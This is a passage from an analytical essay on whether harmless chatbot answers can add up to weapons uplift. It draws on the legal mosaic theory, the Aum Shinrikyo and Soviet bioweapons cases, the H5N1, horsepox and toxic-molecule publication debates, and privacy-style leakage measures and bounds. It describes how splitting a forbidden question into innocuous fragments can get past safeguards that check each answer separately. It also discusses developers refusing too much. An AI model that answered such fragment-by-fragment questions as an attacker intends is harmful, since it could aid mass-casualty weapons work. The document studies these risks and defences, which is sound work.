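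Righetti faces the same difficulty when he estimates the effect of an imagined future AI system. The system would raise the share of science graduates able to do the technical work by ten percentage points, and would also help attackers to plan. In his model the number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Most of the newcomers belong to groups that he thinks are less likely to want to attack anyone. He also leaves one later factor unchanged, because he expects the AI system's help to roughly make up for the newcomers being less able than the graduates who used to get that far. His uncertainty ranges are very wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% before and from 0.15% to about 13% after. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave medians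 of 0.1% and 0.6%.

The hints may also share a cause. If a chatbot has misunderstood the user's process, it may give her a wrong range and then a wrong diagnosis that fits it. Six answers from one chatbot would then be less independent than answers from six different advisers. This could make a set of fragments much less useful than the product suggests, or more useful if the chatbot has understood the process well and each answer builds on the last.

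### The mosaic theory

Governments worried about harmless facts adding up long before chatbots existed. Officials who release documents worry that a foreign intelligence service will collect many unimportant facts and work out an important one. American lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, quotes the legal scholar David Pozen's definition, in which items "of limited or no utility" by themselves gain significance when someone combines them with others. Privacy researchers have studied a similar problem with personal data.

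Courts accepted the idea in the 1970s. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court said that something trivial to an outsider may look very important to a person with "a broad view of the scene". In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), another appeals court compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces.

US secrecy rules contain a narrower version of this idea. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an earlier presidential order on classification, Executive Order 13292. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that itself meets the standard for secrecy and that the separate items don't reveal. NASA's regulation, *§ 1203.302*, has the same two conditions. So the collection has to reveal something further, however many items it contains, and in principle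 the official should be able to say what that is.

Some specialists thought that even this went too far. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter that first appeared as an article in 1992, argues that a plain collection of unclassified items should never be secret. The author reasons that releasing an unclassified item does no damage, and that any number of zeros add up to zero. If a collection does reveal a secret, an official made a mistake by leaving at least one of the items unclassified. Under what the chapter calls the keystone principle, nobody should be able to divide a secret entirely into public parts.

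The argument that harmless answers sum to zero harm is weak, because it assumes that damage adds. In the search for two settings, neither hint alone made success on the first attempt likely, but both together made it certain. The keystone principle is a stronger argument. In a chain where every step must work, an official who protects one hard step protects the whole chain and can release the rest. But this works only if the official knows in advance which step is the keystone and the adversary has no substitute for it.

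A footnote in the same chapter raises a problem that applies fairly well to chatbots. An official deciding what to release might find that each item, taken separately, does more good than harm. But the risks of the items may add up in full, while their benefits overlap and so count only once. The whole collection can then do more harm than good.

The chapter treats a collection differently if an expert has chosen its contents or commented on what is reliable. The expert has then added information that may be secret in itself or become secret when combined with the rest. A clerk who alphabetizes the titles of public reports adds no such information. A chatbot that picks out the two facts that matter for a user's problem is doing the expert's job, so even someone who accepted the chapter's strict rule could worry about its answer.

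Sometimes harmless pieces of information become sensitive because of the order they are in. In a 1978 case, someone asked the National Security Council for a list of its policy studies, including titles that were not secret. Officials argued that the list, which was in date order, would show foreign analysts what worried the government and how it reacted to events. The court let them withhold the list but left open a later request for the unclassified titles in "scrambled" sequence.

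### The Progressive's article

The government took the idea furthest in the *Progressive* case of 1979, over the magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. It argued that it could censor even information from public sources if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that would do the country immediate and irreparable harm. Its lawyers said the danger came from concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. The magazine replied that a guess about future harm could not justify stopping publication in peacetime.

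Warren ruled for the government, but his decision doesn't show that a court will suppress an article compiled entirely from public information. He found that some of the article's concepts were not public, and that the parts that had appeared in scattered sources now formed a more accurate and complete account than any in print. Because both findings favored the government, he never had to decide how he would rule if every piece had been public. He could also rely on a statute that forbade people to communicate this kind of nuclear information when they had reason to believe it would injure the United States, and no such law covers most facts.

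His reasoning depended heavily on the size of the possible harm. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, whereas he feared that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war, which would be irreversible. He called this a "disparity of risk". His reasoning resembles the argument that even a 0.3% chance matters when success would be catastrophic. The weakness of both is that a large enough imagined harm can outweigh almost any benefit, however unlikely that harm is.

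Warren had little way to check how large the chance was. Both sides filed statements from distinguished scientists, who disagreed about how much the article would help anyone. He considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him but decided that it would only produce more opinions. He concluded that wise and patriotic people could hold "diametrically opposite opinions" on the matter.

### Could the theory justify withholding anything?

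As a law student, Pozen criticised the mosaic theory in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. WNYC Studios, which interviewed him, summarised his view as that the theory is inherently especially prone to abuse. Any fact might be the one an adversary is missing, so an official can use the theory to withhold anything. Pozen also objected that such claims are hard to test. An agency need not show what other facts the adversary could combine with the one it withholds, and if a release causes no harm, the agency can always say that the adversary hasn't finished putting the facts together.

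Jaffer (2010) makes a similar complaint in *The Mosaic Theory*, pointing out that nobody disputes the theory as a statement of fact, but that people usually use it to argue for a particular act of secrecy. The fact that small pieces of information can combine doesn't show that the particular pieces being withheld will. A former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition also told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify almost any refusal, and that a growing range of agencies were relying on it.

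The government replies that outsiders are badly placed to judge, because an agency knows what its adversaries are looking for and what they already have, and a judge or a journalist does not. Courts have often accepted this. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under the Army's own regulation, a single unit's rating was not secret, and a district court ordered the release. The appeals court reversed the order, relying on statements from generals that the ratings had always been secret and that the full set was more sensitive than its parts. It also accepted the Army's reading of its own regulation. The generals may have been right, since a complete list would show a good deal about the strength of the whole Army. But the court had little way to check, which was Pozen's complaint.

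Much of his criticism applies to AI companies. A developer could defend any refusal by saying that the answer might be the last piece someone needs to build a weapon. A chemistry student who is refused an explanation can't challenge that claim in court, whereas the reporter had two courts to turn to. A company has more reason than an agency to answer questions, because it loses customers when it refuses, but after a scandal it too may find it convenient to refuse too much.

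The objection that nobody can test the claim is weaker for AI developers than for agencies. An agency can't release a document to half of its adversaries and compare them with the other half, but a developer can make that kind of comparison in an uplift study. A developer can also give an expert a record of a conversation and ask how much the answers would have helped someone, with and without the last one. Neither method settles the matter, but either could prove a developer wrong about a particular set of fragments, and Warren had no such test.

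The government's reply applies less well to AI companies, because it rests on the agency's broad view of what the adversary knows and wants. An AI company may not know which books a user has or what another company's chatbot has told her. A developer with specialists on its staff may well judge better than the public which facts matter for weapons in general. But it has no comparable advantage in judging what a particular user is missing, and the value of a fragment depends mostly on that.

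A developer who wants to rely on the mosaic argument honestly could meet the conditions in the US rule on compilations by naming the capability that the answers would add up to and showing that the separate answers don't already reveal it. That would exclude the vaguest claims, but it wouldn't settle how many pieces are too many. *Classification of Compilations of Information* mentions a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is public and the list of all 500 is secret. The puzzle is whether a list of 23 would be secret, or a list of 498. The chain of six steps has no natural cutoff either, because every hint multiplies the chance of success by the same 1.6. The developer has to decide what chance of success it will tolerate, and for whom, and then work out how many hints that allows.

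## What do past cases in chemistry and biology show about missing details?

Nobody knows the chance of success at each step of a real weapons project, because such projects are rare and secret. But past cases can show what kinds of knowledge people had and lacked when they failed. Scientists have also argued publicly about which details to leave out of papers on bird flu and horsepox, and chatbot developers now face much the same decision.

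### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. Its nerve agent, sarin, killed 20 people in two attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its biological weapons appear to have harmed nobody. Both efforts had the same leaders, wealth and need for secrecy, so comparing them is more informative than comparing the efforts of two unrelated groups.

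The most detailed account comes from a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about the biological work before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the weapons that had caused casualties. Bleek worked on the early stages of the project, so he isn't an independent reviewer of it.

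The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built substantial facilities for them. The head of its biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. But the programme depended on bacteria, and its head was an expert in a neighbouring field. Bleek says that he lacked the tacit knowledge needed to work with bacteria.

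Danzig contrasted the two programmes when he presented the study, which was published by the think tank CNAS. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." On this view, written knowledge took the cult much further in chemistry than in biology.

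In his remark about chemistry, though, the recipe was enough only for people with the right training. Knowledge also wasn't the only thing that helped the cult, since it could buy what it needed for its chemical work on the open market. The chemical programme still had many failures. Bleek reports that the cult's attempts to assassinate particular people with several other chemical agents consistently failed. The difference between chemistry and biology is therefore one of degree.

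A single well-chosen hint almost certainly couldn't have rescued the biological programme. Bleek thinks it would have failed even with fewer problems. The cult seems not to have obtained an effective agent, and if it had, it would probably have had trouble growing it, handling it safely and spreading it. A hint that solved one of these problems would have left the others.

An adviser available at every stage might have made more difference, and this is closer to what people fear from AI. Righetti calls such a system an "AI Lab Coach", which would teach specialised skills and troubleshoot experiments. He considers it one of three kinds of AI capability that could lower the technical barriers to an attack by a lone actor.

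More technical information would not have solved two of Aum Shinrikyo's problems, dishonest internal reporting and police interference. Even a good coach needs honest reports of what went wrong, but according to CNAS, the cult's leaders embellished the progress of their pet projects to please its founder, Shoko Asahara. The Japanese police were remarkably lax, but their occasional actions still made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times.

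According to Bleek, Asahara came to believe that his group had failed because American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek doubts that they were. Still, Asahara's explanation doesn't fit Bostrom's attention hazard, which assumes that publicity directs people towards things that work.

One very strange cult, Aum Shinrikyo, is a weak basis for general rules. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) described it as the only group that had tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale, so there was little to compare it with. Bleek finds it reassuring that the work was harder than people often suppose, but worrying that the cult kept trying after repeated failures. The cult also bungled the work, so a more competent group might get further.

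People still use Aum as the standard example. In *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 Irish Times article, several people working on biological risk mention the cult as the kind of group that AI might help. The article then describes the cult's sarin attack, which was chemical. Aum's attempt to make biological weapons is more relevant to biological risk, and it failed even though the group was rich and determined. The case is still alarming if AI can supply the practical skill that the group lacked.

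### Instructions without the people who wrote them

State programmes had far more resources than Aum, but they also had trouble with practical knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, has made the fullest case that this is the main barrier. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues from the American and Soviet programmes that a state can gather the information and experts it needs and still fail. Much depends on how managers organise the work and whether staff can learn from each other. She finds the same constraints in South Africa's smaller programme and in Aum's. Secrecy makes them worse by restricting how knowledge spreads.

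Her best example is in a more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed a biological weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a plant in Kazakhstan for production, but the plant's staff could not make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the plant then took three more years of experiments and testing. The plant took five years to achieve production, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. A second Soviet weapon also needed its designers' help on site.

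This is stronger evidence than the TEA laser case. The physicists who failed to build the laser had only papers, some deliberately vague, while the Soviet plant had full instructions from colleagues who wanted it to succeed, and these were still not enough.

The three years after the designers arrived may be even more relevant to chatbots. The designers knew the weapon better than anyone and could see the equipment and watch each attempt, but the plant still needed a long period of testing. A chatbot would have been a worse adviser in each of these respects. However, the plant was an industrial site, and a small group with smaller aims might have less to adapt. Nobody knows how long the plant would have needed without the designers, so we also can't tell how much time they saved.

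Ouagrham-Gormley thinks many analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that an expert could put into words. Some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who may not even know she has it. Some is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Some is part of how an organisation works. A chatbot could explain a great deal to one user without giving him any of this team knowledge.

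She also criticizes assessments of new technology for concentrating on the earliest stage, when someone designs or obtains an agent. Turning an agent into a weapon involves later stages that require different skills and have to fit together. She worries that people will mistake progress at one stage for progress on the whole project, whereas Murray and colleagues feared that testing one ability at a time would hide small gains. Both could be right, since a test of one stage can't show what happens at the others.

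In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel warns that AI systems that look for signs of secret weapons programmes can work only with information that someone can quantify or codify. They are not useful for judging the tacit side of the work, which mattered in past programmes. The same limit should apply to some extent to a chatbot that advises a weapons maker, although Vogel doesn't argue this. She says that AI could become a concern for weapons development, but that the possibility "remains distant".

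Programmes can fail for reasons unrelated to skill, which weakens the historical argument. Cross and Carus (2025) weigh technology against other considerations, such as military usefulness and bureaucracy, in explaining why states adopt biological weapons. If a government gave up because its generals saw no use for the weapon, we learn little from its failure about how hard the work was. This objection doesn't apply to the Soviet plant, where work continued until it succeeded.

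### Can the missing skill be bought or explained?

The usual reply to Ouagrham-Gormley is that a task can come to require less skill. A company may sell the hard part as a kit or service, a machine may take it over, or someone may finally explain it well. If so, the Soviet experience, now decades old, may overstate how much skill the work requires today.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews evidence for the first two of these changes. Commercial suppliers now widely offer laboratory services that only specialised facilities used to provide, and AI systems have written instructions that laboratory robots carried out successfully. In both cases the user gets the result without learning the skill. But someone who has learned the skill doesn't need a supplier's permission, whereas a supplier can check an order and refuse it, so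 the review treats this step as a natural place for a safeguard.

Explanation matters more for leakage, because chatbots mainly produce text. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence from a harmless setting that models can uncover tacit knowledge in experts' behaviour and put it into words for novices. The older method is to ask experts, who often can't say what they are doing, whereas a model can learn from their decisions without needing them to explain. This could bring out one kind of knowledge that Collins described, the habits that experts follow without realising they matter. But the model needs some record of what the expert did, and much manual work leaves no record.

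The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that general-purpose models can already provide "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) reports results on multiple-choice questions about practical biological work, which OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. The answers were meant to be obscure to anyone who did not work in the field or had not tried the procedure. Every model tested beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with PhDs, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Newer models may well do better.

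These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine can't have any tacit knowledge. They suggest that much of what people call tacit is merely unpublished or hard to find. But a multiple-choice question can test only what its author can put into words, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model's user could do the work.

Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that a user without enough knowledge of the field can't tell whether the AI's advice is right. Even correct instructions wouldn't give the user laboratory skills or teach them how to adjust to local conditions. An expert could judge the advice better but would still have to test it. Her objection is strongest for novices and weaker for someone who can recognise a failed attempt and easily try again.

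She also points out that people have predicted "de-skilling" with each new technology since the 1980s. That record is a reason to be sceptical of the latest prediction, but each technology could still have lowered the barrier without removing it.

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI currently helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. They also cite an analysis according to which this barrier is overstated. Laboratory trials can test this more directly than history can. Chan and colleagues also suggest that experts in adjacent fields may be able to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The head of Aum's biological programme was such an expert, with enough training to understand an explanation but without the practical skill he needed. AI might have explained part of what he lacked, but he would still have had to learn the handling by doing it.

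### Conclusions without methods

The dispute over bird flu began after two research teams altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both studies, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* were preparing to publish them.

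In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on dual-use research, asked journals to publish the general conclusions of the H5N1 studies but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never made such a request before. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses.

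Under the proposal, the conclusion would still warn health officials that the virus might become able to spread between mammals. Most of them would never need to repeat the work, so withholding the rest would hardly affect them, and it might keep others from learning a dangerous procedure. Fewer laboratories might also handle the viruses, which would reduce the chance of an accident.

Kawaoka argued for publishing everything. He and Fouchier presented their data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012. In Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, he said that his team had explained at the meeting what the data contributed to science and public health, and that evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild had clarified the threat. If such a virus might arise naturally, the people monitoring for it would benefit from knowing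 in detail what to look for. Other scientists also can't properly check a conclusion without seeing the methods behind it. According to the article, Paul Keim, who chaired the US advisory board and attended the meeting, was reportedly "disappointed" by the meeting's recommendation to publish.

Redaction also posed a practical difficulty. The journals had agreed in principle to remove details from the papers if the government found a way to get those details to researchers who needed them. Someone would then have had to decide, case by case, who those researchers were, and stop them from passing the details on.

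The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to examine revised versions of both papers, and this time it recommended full publication (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The vote was unanimous on Kawaoka's paper but 12 to 6 on Fouchier's, according to KFF, a health policy organisation. The government accepted the recommendation in April, Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*.

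The board was judging revised papers and had heard new evidence, and it changed its view of which details to withhold without rejecting the idea of withholding them. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that the board wanted some additional information, which Fouchier had told its members, to stay out of his paper.

The experiments required tacit knowledge, so an untrained reader could hardly have repeated them from a paper, which weakens the case for withholding methods. A leading virologist, meanwhile, might have worked out a method from the conclusion alone. Redaction would have protected best against people skilled enough to follow a method but not to devise one. Nobody knew how many such people there were or whether any of them wanted to hurt anyone, so the two sides could agree on what was in the papers and still disagree about the risk.

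### Is a demonstration itself a hint?

The conclusion of the horsepox work was at least as controversial as its methods. In 2016 Canadian researchers led by David Evans at the University of Alberta told a World Health Organization committee that they had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus. They said it had taken six months and $100,000, according to *Policy case study synthesis of horsepox virus 2018* (Berger, 2024). They published their paper in January 2018.

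Horsepox doesn't infect humans, and critics accepted that the experiment was physically harmless. They worried about the related virus that causes smallpox. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publication lowered the technical hurdles to making that virus. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) said the work crossed a red line in biosecurity.

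Evans replied, in CIDRAP News' *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field." This claim about uplift is reasonable if he was right about what the field knew. But Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, also presented the work as an advance. They wrote that horsepox was the largest virus anyone had yet assembled, and that probably no viral pathogen was now beyond the reach of synthetic biology.

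The two statements are compatible if the methods were old but their success on something so large was new. According to Berger, one of the researchers' stated aims was to show that it could be done. In that case, the defence that the methods were well known doesn't answer the worry about feasibility, because the main thing a reader could learn from the paper was that the methods had worked.

How much anyone learned from that depended on what they had expected. A scientist who was 95% sure the synthesis would work gained less than a tenth of a bit of information from its success. One who had thought the chances were even gained a full bit, and one who had given it a 10% chance gained more than three. If Evans was right about his field, most experts were probably close to 95% sure. Outsiders may have been more surprised, but they were also less able to act on what they learned.

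The reported time and cost may have been more informative than the success itself. Someone deciding whether to attempt a project wants to know if it will take months or decades, and Righetti estimates that the number of would-be attackers falls quickly as the required effort grows. A low figure could lead more people to try. It could also mislead them, because it came from an experienced laboratory and is a poor guide to how long anyone else would take.

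*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) objects mainly to how widely the horsepox method was publicised. It accepts that the benefits may have justified disclosure, but still calls the wide publicity an example of an information hazard. The critics had a similar problem, because they couldn't explain why horsepox mattered without telling more people about its implications for smallpox. Staying silent would have avoided this but made better oversight less likely.

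When the paper appeared, the result could no longer be kept secret, because the researchers had told the World Health Organization's committee in 2016. Refusing publication could have withheld only the details. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, said that people should have weighed the risks from the outset and that no clear or routine process existed for doing so before publication. If the fact that something works is itself the hazard, people need to consider it before the experiment.

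### A list of toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company, had AI software that proposed molecules as possible medicines. After the company was invited to speak at a conference about the risks of its technology, its researchers redirected the software to look for toxic molecules. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold in under six hours, including known nerve agents and new compounds that might be even more toxic.

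Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described the experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), and the news spread widely. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team later briefed the White House's science office. Filippa Lentzos hoped the work would be a useful starting point for policy.

A list like this is much less informative than the number of molecules suggests. The software only predicted that the new compounds were toxic, and it could have been wrong. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) quotes the researchers' own phrase, "virtual potential toxic molecules". The list also included known nerve agents, which is some evidence that the software was detecting real toxicity, but people already knew without AI that those were poisonous.

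The list is also long. Someone who thought all 40,000 candidates equally promising would have about 15 bits of uncertainty about which to choose. Investigating them at one a day would take almost 110 years. Starting with the highest scores would mean relying on predictions that had not yet been checked.

Someone who picks a molecule from a list of candidates has its structure, but the list doesn't provide a way to make it. They would need to find out whether anyone can make it, and by what route. They would also need equipment, materials and enough practical skill to do the work without poisoning themselves, and they would still have no means of using the molecule as a weapon. Chan and colleagues similarly treat predicting a property, designing a sequence and constructing a viable organism as separate technical achievements in biology. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*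 makes the related point in its title that the software only offered suggestions.

Von Csefalvay scorned the alarm, remarking that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. Aum's history partly supports him. The cult killed people with an already well-known agent, and its difficulties did not come from a shortage of poisons to choose from, so the names of 40,000 more would have been close to useless to a group in its position.

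A list of molecules is more useful, however, to a group that can make them. A promising new candidate might help a state laboratory that already has trained chemists and suitable equipment, or a smaller group if services and automation made production much easier. Urbina and colleagues had also shown that the design step took little time or effort, which hinted at feasibility, as the horsepox paper did. They wrote that they had "still crossed a grey moral boundary", even though they had made nothing. Their hint concerned the choice of a molecule, and neither Aum nor the Soviet plant had failed because it lacked one to make.

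## How is leakage measured, and what limits does theory set?

A developer who wants to limit leakage needs a way to measure how much someone learns from each answer and to add up those amounts over a conversation. Researchers who protect personal data faced the same problem earlier. They first tried removing the obviously sensitive parts, which failed for much the same reason that checking each answer separately can fail.

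### Removing the names

Netflix, then a film rental service, published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers for a contest, without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that someone who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings could often pick out that person's record, even if the dates were off by two weeks and some of the ratings were wrong. The researchers used reviews posted on a public film website to identify the records of some known users and uncover their apparent political preferences.

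No single rating identifies anyone, because hundreds of other people usually gave the same film the same score. But picking one person out of 500,000 takes only about 19 bits of information. Suppose one subscriber in 16 gave a particular film the same score in the same fortnight. Knowing that someone is in this group provides four bits and leaves about 31,000 candidates. Five such facts, if they are independent, provide 20 bits, and on average fewer than one other subscriber will match all five by chance.

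Medical data had the same weakness. Massachusetts hospital records without names could be identified by joining them to a public voter list. One remedy, called k-anonymity, requires the publisher to decide which columns an outsider might already know, such as a patient's age, and to blur them until every combination of values matches at least k people. This fails if all k people have the same illness, since the outsider then learns the diagnosis without knowing which record is whose. It also depends on guessing correctly what outsiders know. Narayanan and Shmatikov considered this impossible for data like film ratings, because one subscriber's friends may know things that another's don't. Blurring every column would remove the need to guess, but it would also make the data useless to the people they were meant for.

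### Adding noise and keeping accounts

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006, limits how much any reply can depend on one person's data, whatever else the reader knows. It doesn't require sorting facts into safe and dangerous ones. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how the data holder adds a controlled amount of noise so that no individual's data significantly influences the result.

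An old survey trick shows how this works. An interviewer wants to know how many people have shoplifted. Each person secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A shoplifter says yes three times in four, and anyone else one time in four. If 30% of people have shoplifted, a yes raises the interviewer's confidence that a particular person has shoplifted only from 30% to 56%. But because she knows how the coins distort the total, she can still estimate the overall share from 1,000 people's answers, typically to within about three percentage points.

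If she asks the same man again and he tosses fresh coins, a second yes raises her confidence that he has shoplifted to 79%. A shoplifter is three times as likely as anyone else to say yes once, and nine times as likely to say yes twice. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms add, so a data holder can set a total budget and count each reply against it.

Repeated questions also leak information in conversations with language models. In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026), test firms each asked 16 questions about the same prices and costs, disguising the numbers before sending them. An attacker recovered more of the numbers as the questions accumulated when a firm changed the disguise each time, but only about as much as from a single question when the firm kept the same disguise.

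The comparison with privacy has an important weakness. Adding noise works for surveys because the researcher wants an accurate total, to which each person contributes very little, and doesn't need precise data about any individual. But a chatbot's honest user often wants the same fact that the developer is trying to keep from a malicious user. If a temperature is blurred enough to be useless to the malicious user, it is also useless to the honest one.

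### What the asker can infer

Glukhov and colleagues apply the privacy researchers' approach to chatbots. They ask what a person could infer from all of a model's outputs, even if none of them is forbidden, whereas safety tests usually check whether someone made the model produce a forbidden output.

They call their measure impermissible information leakage. It requires a forbidden question with a known correct answer. Let p_before be the probability that the asker assigned to that answer before talking to the model, and p_after the probability he assigns to it afterwards. Then:

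leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

As a harmless example, suppose a cook wants to know which of four crystal forms gives chocolate its gloss. With no prior knowledge, she gives each form a probability of 0.25. After asking a chatbot several questions about how the forms melt, she gives the correct one, Form V, a probability of 0.85. That is 3.4 times her initial probability, and the natural logarithm of 3.4 is 1.22, so the leakage is 0.85 × 1.22, or 1.04. Complete certainty in Form V would have scored 1.39, so the leakage was about three quarters of the maximum.

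| Before | After | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.92 | −0.09 |

The second and third rows show why the formula multiplies by p_after. The asker's confidence rises ninefold in both, so the logarithm is the same. But the asker in the second row is now nearly sure of the right answer, while the asker in the third still gives it less than a 1% chance. Multiplying by p_after makes the leakage in the second row 100 times that in the third.

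Counting how often the asker picks the right option before and after would be simpler, but it would miss changes in confidence. If the cook already leaned towards Form V at 0.4 and finished at 0.95, she would pick the same option both times and the count would show no leakage.

In the last row the chatbot has misled the cook, and the leakage is slightly negative. If it had convinced her completely of a wrong form, the leakage would be zero. Mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, would count this as a large gain because it includes certainty about any answer. Glukhov and colleagues deliberately leave this gain out, since a developer has no reason to mind if an attacker becomes sure of something harmless. This is reasonable for weapons, but developers also need other measures, because this one treats a chatbot that convinces users of a wrong answer as perfectly safe.

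The formula also doesn't account for how much the forbidden fact matters. A leakage of 1.04 on a minor detail counts the same as 1.04 on the one step someone was stuck on. A developer could weight the questions by importance, but someone would have to choose the weights.

### Adding up the answers

The formula can cover a whole conversation, or several, because p_after can reflect everything the asker has read, so it suits leakage better than a test that scores one output at a time. But checking a conversation afterwards doesn't prevent leakage, and a developer can't check every possible set of questions beforehand. Glukhov and colleagues therefore assume a safeguard limits the average leakage from any single answer, and ask how much k answers could leak together.

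Their bound on the leakage from k answers is k times the limit for one answer, plus a term for dependence between the answers. If the limit is 0.05 and the dependence term is zero, ten answers leak at most 0.5. The extra term is necessary because two answers can reveal something together even if neither reveals anything alone. Suppose a chatbot gives the cook the sum of the right temperature and a secret random number, and later gives her the number. If the number could be anything, neither answer alone tells her anything about the temperature, but once she has both she can subtract the number from the sum to find it.

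According to the paper, the term disappears when the truth completely determines each answer, and leakage then adds up. This doesn't seem right for a measure that counts only the forbidden answer. Suppose three answers each rule out one wrong crystal form. Each alone would raise the cook's confidence in Form V from 0.25 to 0.33, a leakage of 0.10, so under the bound the three together should leak no more than about 0.29. But together they leave only Form V, and the leakage is 1.39. The bound applies to an average over the answers a model might have given. Averaging narrows the gap, but the three separate averages still sum to only 0.22, while the average for all three together is 0.35. The last step of the proof appears to sum over every possible answer, although the definition includes only forbidden ones. The bound does hold for ordinary mutual information.

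The problem arises because the limit was set for a cook who starts with no idea. Ruling out a form tells her more once she has ruled out two others, just as the sixth hint in the six-step chain added more than the first. A developer could avoid this problem by setting the limit for the user who would learn most from the next answer, but the limit would then be much stricter for everyone else.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) uses a similar account to protect private documents. Its "leakage ledger" counts each answer against a budget measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. If one answer has a budget of 4 nats, the chance of guessing the code can't exceed 34%. Budgets add across answers, so four answers about the same document could use 16 nats, more than the code contains, and the guarantee would no longer limit the chance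 of guessing it. The ledger therefore has to cover every answer about the document. A developer worried about weapons would need to do the same for each forbidden question, and would also have to count answers from other chatbots and from books, which its own ledger couldn't record.

### The cost to honest users

Glukhov and colleagues adapt the survey trick to show what a safeguard with a guaranteed limit on leakage could look like. The model prepares its reply as usual, and a random draw then decides whether the user receives it or a blank. If the model's most revealing possible reply would leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, the draw can let through only one reply in ten. If blanks are worthless to honest users, the model's usefulness to them also falls to a tenth.

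If leakage adds up across answers, keeping the total for ten answers to 0.05 would mean limiting each to 0.005, so the system could give the reply only one time in a hundred. It would also need to store each draw and reuse it when the same question is repeated. With a fresh draw each time, someone who asked ten times would raise their chance of getting the reply at least once from 1% to nearly 10%.

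Glukhov and colleagues don't suggest selling a chatbot with this safeguard, and nobody would pay for one. The safeguard makes a chatbot so much less useful partly because the random draw ignores the question. Wherever the developer applies it, a harmless question goes unanswered as often as the worst one. Refusing only the revealing questions would serve honest users better, but the guarantee assumes that the asker learns nothing from a blank. Someone could learn from a selective refusal, as when a model discusses seven of a cook's explanations and refuses to discuss the eighth.

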